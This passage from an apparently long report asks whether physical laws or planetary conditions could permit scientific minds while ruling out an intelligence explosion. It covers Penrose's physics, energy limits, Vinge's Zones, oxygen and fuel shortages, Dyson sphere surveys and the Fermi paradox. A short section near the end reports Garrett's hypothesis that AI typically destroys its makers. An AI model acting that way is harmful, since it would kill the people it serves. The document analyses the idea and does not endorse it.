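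The question is then whether the best engineering that evolved minds can do is good enough to start the loop. Physicalism doesn't guarantee that it is. But a species can build things that none of its members could build alone, as large groups of specialists do when they make modern computer chips. Chalmers also notes that the loop could start with a machine less intelligent than its makers, if that machine could improve itself. On Earth, AI already does part of the research that leads to better AI, which is some evidence that humans can at least start the loop, though a species elsewhere might have worse materials or weaker methods.

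*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes a related objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He points out that being able to picture a future doesn't make it likely or even possible, and lists domed cities, underwater cities and commuting by jet pack, which people imagined in his childhood but which never arrived. This is a fair warning to forecasters, but several of his examples failed because they were expensive and few people wanted them. A determined civilisation could probably build a domed city, so our world permits one even though it has none.

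### Which premises do the work

Muehlhauser put the most weight on premise 1, but the argument depends on it less than on the other premises. It makes premise 2 more plausible, because tools can act on a physical mechanism. But a species whose minds were partly nonphysical could still become more intelligent by breeding selectively, as long as intelligence ran in families. Premise 3 is very likely true of any technological species, but it means only that some better mind is possible, and an explosion requires much better minds.

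The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 4. Premise 2 leaves open how long it takes to alter a mind, and premise 4 leaves open how much each improvement adds to the next. Suppose that a species can improve only its own brains, that each generation takes 40 years to grow up and learn science, and that each is 1 per cent better at the work than the last. All four premises are true of this species, but its ability would double only about every 2,800 years, which is too slow to be an explosion.

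## Laws of physics that would allow minds but block the loop

To rule out an intelligence explosion everywhere, the laws of physics would have to make one of the four premises false, or very weak, without making life impossible. Few people have tried to design such a universe. Two of the five candidates below come from published work: Roger Penrose's theory that minds depend on physics no computer can imitate, and the Zones of Thought in Vernor Vinge's science fiction. The other three, which are new to this report, are a world where brains already run close to the Landauer limit, a world without fast switches, and a world where signals travel slowly.

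Each candidate change to the laws of physics must still allow life that does science and makes tools, but must rule out every way of producing better minds.

### What life needs from physics

Physicists have studied the first test as fine-tuning, the claim that life could exist only if the constants of nature fell within narrow ranges. Luke Barnes's review *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) concludes that only a very small subset of possible laws and constants permits intelligent life. His *Testing the Multiverse* (2017) adds that particle masses and force strengths must fall within tight limits for any atoms or chemistry to exist. If he is right, most changes to the laws of physics would prevent intelligent life as well as an intelligence explosion.

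Others see more room for the constants of physics to vary. Adams (2019), in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, works out the ranges of particle masses and force strengths that would still allow galaxies, working stars and a suitable mix of chemical elements. According to SYFY WIRE's *Was our universe really made for intelligent life*, he thinks that wherever protons, neutrons and larger nuclei are stable, stars or some other process will generally make those nuclei. *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021) treats the degree of tuning as unsettled. *Fundamental constants* (2024) says the effects of anything beyond small changes are difficult to work out, but mentions a 2006 proposal for a universe that might support life without the weak interaction, the force behind some kinds of radioactive decay.

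Removing the weak interaction would not block an explosion, because neither brains nor computer chips depend on it. The altered law has to allow brains but rule out the means of improving them, and chemistry makes this hard. As *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026) explains, the behaviour of atoms and molecules depends on two small numbers, the fine-structure constant (about 1/137, which measures the strength of the electric force) and the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's (about 1/1,836). As long as both are small, the only other thing to adjust in the basic equation of chemistry is the choice of units. Silicon crystals and proteins obey the same equation, so it seems that small changes to the constants could not remove electronics and leave biochemistry as it is.

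Life also needs things to last. In an essay on the website Edge, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that evolution requires laws that stop objects from vanishing or blowing up too often. He credited this stability to quantum mechanics, under which a DNA molecule will almost certainly stay in place for billions of years at room temperature. A molecule that lasts can also store data, and DNA stores it digitally, in an alphabet of four letters. Cells also contain switches, such as the proteins that turn genes on and off. So life like ours already has memory and switches, the two main ingredients of a computer.

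### Minds that depend on noncomputable physics

Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem that no computer could do everything a brain does. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could follow. Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system able to do basic arithmetic, there are true statements the system cannot prove, including the statement that it is consistent. Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas argue that people can often see that such a system is consistent, and therefore know something it cannot prove (summarised in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025).

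In a reply to critics, Penrose (1996) gave a more careful version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a system F captures every method of proof that people could ever use.
2. A mathematician considers the possibility "I am F". If so, F must be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. A larger system F′, which adds the statement "I am F" to F, must be sound too.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement that F′ cannot prove.
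4. The mathematician has just seen that this statement is true if "I am F" is true. F′ was supposed to capture everything the mathematician could see on that assumption, so the mathematician cannot be F.

Chalmers objected to the second step, because a reasoner who claims to know that their own reasoning is sound runs into a contradiction. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the argument considers only statements of the form "this computation never stops". Few experts think the general strategy works. Raatikainen, a philosopher, lists many logicians and philosophers who have found such arguments flawed, beginning with Gödel and Turing. A common objection is that people can't tell whether a system as complicated as a whole brain is consistent, and human reasoning may well be inconsistent.

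Penrose also needed a physical process that no computer can imitate. He proposed that gravity collapses quantum superpositions, in which a system is in several states at once, and that the outcome is noncomputable. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that these collapses happen in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Penrose called his reasons for expecting the collapse to be noncomputable "far from conclusive".

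The usual objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for quantum superpositions to last long enough to matter. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites the physicist Max Tegmark's calculation that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the activity of neurons takes between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds. Even the longest superposition would last only a ten-billionth as long as the fastest neural activity. Hameroff and colleagues dispute the calculation, and some researchers have recently reported measuring quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, but these claims remain contested. Even if confirmed, such effects would not show that anything in the brain is noncomputable, since computers can simulate ordinary quantum effects, though slowly.

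If Penrose is right, the physics he describes is that of our own world, so it allows minds. Ordinary computers could never fully replace researchers, and a brain emulation running on one would lack whatever microtubules contribute. But computers could still do much of the work. If noncomputable understanding takes up 10 per cent of research time and machines do the rest instantly, research becomes ten times faster and then stops speeding up, unless the human researchers also improve.

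People with noncomputable brains could still improve through genetic selection and editing, because genes would influence their brains just as they influence ours. Scientists might also grow brain tissue in a laboratory and connect it to computers, so that the tissue supplied the understanding and the computers did everything else. Penrose told Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, that people who knew how to harness the new physics could in principle build a genuinely intelligent device that was neither a computer nor human, and perhaps not even biological.

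Quantum mechanics forbids exactly copying an unknown quantum state, so the owners of such devices might have to grow or train each one separately. This would lengthen each pass around the amplification loop, but the loop would still exist.

A stricter version makes minds wholly nonphysical. Suppose a law of nature attaches a mind of fixed ability to every body of the right kind, and no change to the body alters that ability. Breeding, gene editing and machines would then all fail to increase intelligence. Our world is clearly not like this, since alcohol and head injuries affect how well people think. It would also be strange for natural selection to produce a large brain that uses a lot of energy but makes no difference to intelligence.

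### Brains that already run near the Landauer limit

In the next world, evolution has produced brains far more efficient than ours, and a new law forbids reversible computing, so every operation has to erase at least one bit. A brain that uses 20 watts at body temperature can then erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Suppose this species' brains erase 7 × 10²⁰. Their efficiency could improve only tenfold, or about 3.3 doublings, which is too little for an explosion through better hardware alone.

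The species can still use more power. The table assumes eight billion people and a planet that receives as much sunlight as Earth.

| Energy used for thinking | Watts | Gain from energy alone | Gain with tenfold efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own brains | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 1 | 10 |
| All the power humanity uses today | 2 × 10¹³ | About 125 | About 1,250 |
| About 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet | 10¹⁶ | About 60,000 | About 600,000 |

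The bottom row allows about 19 doublings. Machines or specially grown tissue could use this power to run more minds, or a few much bigger ones. Takahashi (2023) similarly concludes in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that physics in our world allows a cheap device that computes as much as a brain, but that performance far beyond a human's would take a lot of energy on conventional computers.

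To block an explosion, the laws would have to cap energy too. If the species could never use more than ten times the power its brains use, the total gain would be 100-fold, or fewer than seven doublings. It is hard to see how a law could do this without starving the species. All human brains together use only about a millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, because plants capture little of it and every later step in the food chain loses most of the rest. An animal at the end of a food chain will nearly always have far more energy around it than its brain consumes, so the cap would have to stop the species from using energy that plants can use.

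Another way to build this world would be to leave brains as they are and raise the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Our brains use roughly a million times the minimum, so it would have to rise about 100,000-fold. Erasing one bit would then take the energy from nearly 4,000 molecules of ATP, the fuel that powers cells. Cells also erase information, for instance when they correct errors in newly copied DNA, and they probably could not supply that much energy, so this version fails the first test.

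Even a strict energy cap would leave room for minds to improve, because the Landauer limit restricts how many operations a mind can perform, but not how well it uses them. To sort a million names, a person could compare every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A good method takes 25,000 times fewer, about 20 million. This advantage comes from mathematics, so it would hold in any universe. A species with efficient neurons could still have wasteful ways of learning, and its scientists could look for better ones.

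### A world without fast switches

Suppose that chemistry allows neurons but no material can switch reliably more than 1,000 times a second. Transistors and Drexler's molecular rods would be impossible, but engineers could still build computers from relays, valves or gears, because a computer can be made from any switch that can control other switches.

They would be very large and slow, though. Suppose that training a useful AI takes 10²⁵ multiplications and that each one uses 300 switches once. If the training has to finish within a year, and its steps can run in parallel, it needs about 10¹⁷ switches. The size of the switches then decides whether anyone can build the machine:

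- At one gram each, about as light as a small relay can be, the switches would weigh 100 billion tonnes, roughly 50 times the steel that the world now makes in a year.
- At a nanogram each, about the weight of a small cell, they would weigh 100 tonnes.

Living things in this world already make switches of the smaller size. Its engineers might therefore grow computers instead of manufacturing them, and machine intelligence would become a branch of biotechnology. Brain-computer interfaces would be slabs of cultured tissue. An emulation with about as many parts as a living brain could run at about the same speed, but not a million times faster. Each new machine would take weeks or months to grow.

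The change of law is also hard to justify. Electronics and biochemistry follow from the same equation, so adjusting the constants would not rule out electronics while preserving biochemistry. A direct ban on fast switching would damage life as well. Carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme in blood, can process about a million molecules a second, and its state changes and resets with each reaction. The chemistry of life therefore works far faster than neurons fire, though this doesn't make the enzyme a reliable switch. The law would need to allow fast reactions but forbid every arrangement that used them to control one another.

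### The Game of Life and universal computation

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how little a world needs for computers to be possible. Its universe is a grid of squares, each either live or dead. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are. Every other square is dead at the next step.

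These rules produce patterns that behave like objects. A glider is a group of five live squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps, and a glider gun sends out a steady stream of them. A builder can let a glider stand for 1 and a missing glider for 0, then arrange collisions to act as logic gates. With enough guns and gates, the grid can carry out any computation. In a variant called HighLife, where a dead square with six live neighbours also comes to life, a small pattern can copy itself.

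If such simple laws allow universal computation, a world rich enough to produce scientists will almost certainly allow it too. So someone designing such a world can't expect to rule out computers in principle, only to make them slow, bulky or unreliable.

The Game of Life may not support scientists. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that minds could arise in it, but Penrose doubts this. He points out that Conway's rules lack the subtlety of Newton's mechanics, and even Newton's mechanics cannot explain why atoms are stable. Minsky's condition is also a problem, since nothing in the game is conserved. One stray glider can wreck a large machine, so it is unclear whether anything complicated could survive long enough to evolve. The game therefore allows computers but perhaps not life, which is the reverse of what blocking an explosion requires.

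### Slow signals

If signals travelled slowly, a large mind could not act as a single unit. Takahashi calls this a constraint on locality and notes that a human brain's response time of about 100 milliseconds depends on its size and the speed of its nerve signals. The table shows how wide a mind could be if a signal had to cross it in 100 milliseconds, and how its volume would compare with that of a brain 15 centimetres wide.

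| Fastest signal | Speed in metres per second | Greatest width | Volume compared with a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin nerve fibre | 1 | 10 centimetres | 0.3 times |
| Thick nerve fibre | 100 | 10 metres | 300,000 times |
| Pull on a steel wire | 5,000 | 500 metres | 40 billion times |
| Light | 300 million | 30,000 kilometres | 8 × 10²⁴ times |

Only the signal speed in the top row would limit minds to about the size of a brain. A small animal could live with signals that slow, but a tool-making species needs stiff materials, which carry vibrations at kilometres per second. No physical law would stop its engineers from sending signals along taut wires to build a mind far larger than any skull, though the result would be clumsy.

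Lowering the speed of light would not produce this world either. If the electron's charge and Planck's constant stay the same, the fine-structure constant rises as light slows down. If light travelled at 100 metres a second, the constant would be about 22,000 instead of 1/137. The electron in an ordinary hydrogen atom moves at about 2,200 kilometres a second, which is far faster than light would travel in that world, so atoms like ours and anything made of them could not exist.

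Suppose, all the same, that a law did limit minds to the size of a brain. A society could still have more of them. Takahashi doubts that large numbers of separate agents could replace one large mind without cost, and cites two theorems about distributed computers:

- When a network breaks into parts that cannot communicate, it cannot guarantee both that every part always answers and that all the answers agree.
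- If messages can take arbitrarily long, the failure of a single computer can be enough to prevent a guaranteed agreement in finite time.

As he says, systems can often avoid these difficulties if they can wait for a repair. His main concern is whether an AI could react faster than its rivals and dominate them. Research rarely needs such quick agreement, and scientists made progress for centuries by exchanging letters that took weeks to arrive. Slow signals could keep a planet-sized mind from acting as a single agent, but they would do much less to stop a million laboratories from designing better brains.

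### Vinge's Zones of Thought

Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) limits intelligence directly. It divides the galaxy into four regions with different physical laws:

- In the Unthinking Depths, around the galaxy's centre, only minimal intelligence is possible.
- In the Slow Zone, which contains Earth, people can think but truly intelligent machines cannot exist, and nothing travels faster than light.
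- In the Beyond, artificial intelligence and faster-than-light travel both work.
- In the Transcend, at the edge of the galaxy, live superintelligent beings that nobody else can understand.

Vinge, who helped popularise the idea of a technological singularity, said in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens* that the Zones make the singularity a matter of space instead of time, so a civilisation reaches the next stage by moving outwards. He added that the Zones rest on a magical assumption, and in McCauley's *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009) he called them "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

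In the Slow Zone, machines and emulations fail, and interfaces have no intelligent computer to connect to. Biology still works, at least up to some cap that the rules of the Zones don't specify. But the universe as a whole permits an intelligence explosion, so by the test from the start of this report, the Slow Zone only resembles a planet without the right materials. A patient civilisation could leave and begin an explosion outside it, though a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10,000 years to cross 1,000 light years.

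The characters don't know whether the Zones are natural or artificial. If someone built them, the builders must have been able to change physical law across a galaxy, and they had probably already gone through an intelligence explosion.

If the whole universe were a Slow Zone, with a firm cap on biological intelligence as well, there would be no escape route. Scientists could exist there, but an intelligence explosion could not. This involves no contradiction, so a universe with technological intelligence and no explosion is at least logically possible. But its law would have to depend on how intelligent a system is, whereas the laws we know act on particles and fields regardless of whether they belong to a brain, a chip or a rock. A particle in a brain above the cap would need to behave differently from the same particle in an average brain.

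### No improvement, slow improvement and early stops

The five worlds block the loop to very different degrees.

| World | Machines and emulation | Biology | Interfaces | What happens to the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's physics | Computers cannot replace people, but other devices might | Open | Open, especially with cultured tissue | Probably slower than ours |
| Efficient brains | Open, if there is enough energy | Open, with little efficiency to gain | Open | Stops early only if energy and better methods run out too |
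| No fast switches | Bulky, or grown from cells | Open | Living implants | Slow |
| Slow signals | Many small minds instead of large ones | Open, within a limit on brain size | Short links only | Limits single minds more than societies |
| Vinge's Slow Zone | Closed | Open up to a cap | Little to gain | Stops early, until someone leaves |

The biological route stays open in every row because intelligence could evolve only if it varied and ran in families, and selective breeding needs nothing more. Improvement would therefore be impossible only if nothing physical could change a mind's ability, or if evolution had already brought the species to the highest level its biology allows and every other route were also closed.

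Slow improvement is easier to arrange. It requires that making and testing a mind take a long time compared with having an idea. A species that lived for 1,000 years, thought at our speed and took 300 years to grow up would need 3,000 years for ten rounds of selective breeding. Slowing everything equally would not have this effect. If all chemistry ran 1,000 times slower, thoughts would slow down as much as childhoods and experiments, and the inhabitants would notice no difference.

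The structure of minds could have the same effect. Takahashi notes that a mind is much easier to improve if it consists of modules that engineers can change separately. Suppose a mind has 100 parts, each of which could take any of ten forms. If the parts work independently, engineers can find the best form of each with 1,000 tests. If every part affects every other, they may face 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than any civilisation could test. Takahashi adds that nobody has shown that human-level minds can be modular. But evolution improved brains through small changes, so their parts can't all depend on one another, and a species whose intelligence evolved in the same way would have some scope for improving it piece by piece.

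A world that combined all of these restrictions would be a stronger candidate for having minds without an explosion. Its brains would be within a factor of ten of the energy limit, no switch would be faster than a neuron, signals would move at the speed of nerves, and children would take centuries to grow up. It is doubtful that tool-making life could survive all of this together, since it fares badly under some of the restrictions separately. If it did survive, an explosion could come only from better ways of thinking, which the restrictions would make slow to find and test but would not rule out. If each of ten rounds of improvement doubled its ability, such a species might still become a thousand times more capable, but this would take 3,000 years, which is too slow to call an explosion.

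## Planets without the needed materials, and what the absence of visible aliens shows

Even under our own laws of physics, a planet could lack the materials for an intelligence explosion. Computers are the most demanding requirement, because chipmakers depend on many older industries. Chipmakers need furnaces, since silicon melts at 1,414 °C. They also need metals for wires and machines, plenty of steady power, and clean, dry rooms, because dust or salt water ruins a circuit.

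The elements themselves are probably not the main obstacle. Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by weight. Copper makes up only about 60 parts per million, but hot water underground has concentrated some of it into ores. On a planet without copper ores, miners would have to process about 17,000 tonnes of ordinary rock for each tonne of copper, which would make copper expensive but obtainable.

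### Fire and oxygen

People first reached high temperatures by burning wood and charcoal. Balbi and Frank (2023) argue in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* that this requires air with at least 18 per cent oxygen, so a planet with less could have intelligent life but no advanced technology. Earth's air has 21 per cent.

The threshold comes from experiments in which paper did not burn in air with less than about 16 per cent oxygen, was hard to light below 18.5 per cent, and was certain to light only above 20 per cent. In other tests, the amounts of carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide from a fire began to vary widely below 18 per cent oxygen, which suggests that the material was burning only with oxygen it already contained.

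Animals can live with less oxygen than fires need. Balbi and Frank cite estimates that the smallest animals with a circulatory system need about 2 per cent oxygen, and animals the size of the smallest mammals about 12 per cent. A planet with 14 per cent might have intelligent animals that could not light fires. Earth may have had too little oxygen to sustain fires for a few tens of millions of years, around 180 to 200 million years ago.

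Balbi and Frank also consider substitutes for oxygen and fire. Fluorine and chlorine can support combustion, but they react too readily to build up in an atmosphere, and fluorine easily explodes. A species could instead focus sunlight or use heat from underground. They think burning wood is a much better way to start, because wood is portable, easy to control and available almost everywhere.

Their threshold applies to wood-like fuels in open air. A species could instead burn methane, which needs about 12 per cent oxygen, or hydrogen, which needs about 5 per cent. It could also collect oxygen. In 1779 the physician Jan Ingenhousz showed that underwater leaves release bubbles of oxygen in sunlight, and an upturned gourd could catch them. Burning a kilogram of charcoal takes about 2.7 kilograms of oxygen. If water plants released 25 grams per square metre each day, a pond of about 110 square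 metres could supply that much in a day.

The species would first have to discover burning, which might take a long time if it never saw a fire. Balbi and Frank add that even artificial life would need oxygen in the air for large-scale industry, but that claim seems too strong, because electric furnaces can melt metal without burning anything.

### Oceans without land

A species that lived entirely underwater would have a harder time. *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* (Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan, 2023) estimates that there are about 100 worlds with oceans under ice for every star, but only one world with both land and sea for every 100 stars. If technological species were equally likely to arise on either kind of world, a randomly chosen one would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of living on land.

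Humans may be a fluke, or oceans may be at least 1,000 times worse at producing technological species. Lingam and colleagues suggest several reasons for the second possibility. Water is about 800 times denser than air, so moving through it takes far more energy. Even in pure water an animal can see only about 80 metres, which may give it less reason to plan ahead. Fire is unavailable, and raw materials may lie deep under the sea floor.

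This reasoning treats humans as a random sample of all technological species, and humans are the only such species we know of. It also concerns how often technological species arise in oceans, so it doesn't show that a species that did arise there could never build a computer.

The table compares the heat sources that Lingam and colleagues mention with the temperatures that industry needs.

| Heat source or process | Temperature in °C |
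|---|---|
| Refining crude oil | 370 |
| Some hot springs on the sea floor | Over 400 |
| Making ammonia for fertiliser | 450 |
| Working tin ore for bronze | 750–900 |
| Fresh lava from undersea volcanoes | Well over 1,000 |
| Melting copper | 1,083 |
| Melting silicon | 1,414 |
| Melting iron | 1,535 |

Hot springs are too cool for metalworking. Some lava could melt copper, but seawater quickly cools its surface. Electronics would also need sealed, dry chambers, but that is a smaller problem, since people already make chips partly in vacuum chambers.

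A world with an ocean under ice is the best candidate for a planet that rules out an intelligence explosion, because energy would be scarce there as well. On Saturn's moon Enceladus, the reaction between rock and water that makes hydrogen, a possible food for microbes, may last only about 100 million years. Oxygen might take more than a billion years to build up in such an ocean. But these shortages also make a technological species less likely to evolve there, which was also the problem with most of the altered laws of physics.

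### Planets without coal or oil

A planet could have land, forests and oxygen but no fossil fuels. Dartnell's *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015) concluded that it would be difficult for a society to industrialise without them. One problem is that early machines waste fuel. Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) asks whether anyone would have developed the first, very inefficient steam engines without cheap coal.

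Mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but it is difficult to produce the heat of a blast furnace with them. According to the extract in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, modern industry has few good alternatives to burning something, though the fuel need not be a fossil fuel.

Charcoal can replace coal in much of this work, and some Brazilian companies still use it to make iron. If a tonne of iron takes three tonnes of wood, and a hectare of forest grows ten tonnes of wood a year, then making a million tonnes of iron a year would need 3,000 square kilometres of forest. That is far too little iron for today's world economy, but enough to build dams, generators and a first generation of factories. The dams could then provide electricity for computers. A lack of coal would therefore make industry smaller and slower to develop, but would not make chips impossible.

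### Delays and permanent barriers

None of these shortages would prevent selective breeding for intelligence, which needs no metal or fire. Breeding alone is too slow to be an explosion, but cleverer descendants might work out how to collect oxygen, seal a dry chamber or grow useful computers from living tissue. They would have plenty of time, since a planet can stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

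Most planetary shortages would therefore delay an explosion instead of ruling one out. A permanent barrier would have to be one that even those cleverer descendants could not overcome. An ice-covered ocean with very little energy might present such a barrier, and so might a planet whose only metals lay too deep to reach.

### What an explosion might look like from Earth

Astronomers might be able to test how common intelligence explosions are. A civilisation that went through one might spread through space and surround stars with solar panels, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. After the energy was used, the panels would have to release it as heat, which would appear as extra infrared light. Most estimates of the time needed to settle a whole galaxy are around ten million years, about a thousandth of the age of the Milky Way.

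Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for this heat in 129 nearby galaxies. They modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole, and found that adding Dyson spheres to the model did not improve the match for any galaxy. When they added artificial signals to the data, their method could detect spheres capturing as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies that form few new stars. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have spheres capturing a quarter of their starlight.

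*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covered about 20,000 galaxies and set similar limits on their waste heat. But Curtis and colleagues point out that it excluded galaxies whose infrared colours suggested intense star formation or an active black hole, and that this could also have excluded galaxies with civilisations.

Searches within the Milky Way haven't found a confirmed case either. *Project Hephaistos* (2024) cites earlier work showing that, in the best-constrained case, at most about one star in 100,000 could have a Dyson sphere. The project searched about five million stars and picked out a few candidates with extra infrared light. In *Project Hephaistos* (2026), Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues examined two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the extra infrared came from distant galaxies almost directly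 behind the stars.

These searches would miss most explosions that stayed small. In galaxies that form few new stars and have no dominant active black hole, the typical upper limit on the share of starlight a civilisation could be using was 0.3 per cent. In a galaxy of 100 billion equally bright stars, a civilisation could use the entire output of 300 million and stay within that limit. An explosion confined to one planet would be even harder to detect, because planets already turn the starlight they absorb into infrared.

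### Why the sky might look empty

The simplest explanation is that technological species are rare. Life may seldom begin, or it may usually evolve in places where technology is difficult.

Intelligence explosions might also be rare or limited. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a forum post, argues that unless humans are unique, something must stop growth within the next five to seven orders of magnitude. A commenter replied that the absence of visible aliens could also mean that we are the only civilisation whose light has had time to reach us. The post does not show why a limit on growth is more likely than this explanation.

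A third possibility is that civilisations have intelligence explosions but do not expand into space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's argument that humans want to expand partly for prestige, which would not motivate a rational AI. It replies that what is rational for an AI depends on its goals, and that an AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge might send out probes too quiet for us to notice.

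In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) instead suggests that machines never become conscious, remain tools and stop working once their makers die out. But a machine does not need to be conscious to build copies of itself, so the lack of visible machines is weak evidence about whether machines become conscious.

Finally, aliens may not have had enough time to become visible to us. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) considers "loud" aliens, which spread fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy. If they will eventually fill the universe, a species like ours can see an empty sky only if it appears before they arrive. We would also have little warning of a fast expansion. If a civilisation 100 million light years away spread towards us at 99 per cent of the speed of light, it would arrive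 about a million years after the first light from its expansion.

### An AI that destroys its makers

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that we see no aliens because technical civilisations typically destroy themselves with AI within 100 to 200 years, before they can settle other planets. With optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise, this would leave one or two communicating civilisations in the Milky Way at a time.

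AI-caused extinction may not explain the absence of visible aliens, because an AI that destroyed its makers could itself spread through space. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, another forum post, accepts this objection unless the AI can travel faster than light. In that case, the AI might take over the universe so quickly that nobody would be left to observe it, but known physics gives no reason to expect such travel.

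Garrett also accepts that machine civilisations would be well suited to space travel. A disaster would therefore explain the silence only if it usually destroyed the AI as well as its makers, or if the surviving AI stayed quiet. A nuclear war started by automated weapons, one of Garrett's examples, could destroy both, but it would not require an intelligence explosion because it could happen before any AI was able to improve itself.

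### How little the silence reveals

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 why we see no aliens when there are so many stars where they could have evolved. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this looks like a paradox only because people replace very uncertain numbers with single best guesses.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star. If every factor is 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and finding none would be very unlikely. But if each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, some combinations make intelligent life extremely rare, and about 21 per cent of galaxies have none.

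Sandberg and colleagues then used realistic ranges for the actual factors, including enormous uncertainty about how often life begins. They calculated how likely we are to be alone, before and after accounting for different observations.

| Observation | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 random stars | 53% | 39% |
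| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a large survey of galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row depends on assumptions about how settlement works. In every case, the absence of visible aliens mainly lowers the estimate of how often life begins, because that is the most uncertain factor. It hardly changes the estimate of how long civilisations last.

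None of the factors measures how often explosions happen, and an empty sky might be only weak evidence about whether they are possible. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that technological species are so rare that the sky would look empty anyway. Suppose there is also, independently, a 50 per cent chance that explosions are possible, and that if they are, common species would certainly expand where we could see them. An empty sky then rules out only the case in which species are common and explosions are possible. The other three cases remain equally likely, so the chance that explosions are possible falls from a half to a third. If the chance that species are rare were 90 per cent, the chance that explosions are possible would fall only to 47 per cent.

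Civilisations might also expand visibly without an intelligence explosion, for instance by using ordinary self-replicating robots. If they always did, the absence of visible aliens would rule out civilisations being common whether or not explosions were possible, so the chance that explosions are possible would stay at a half.
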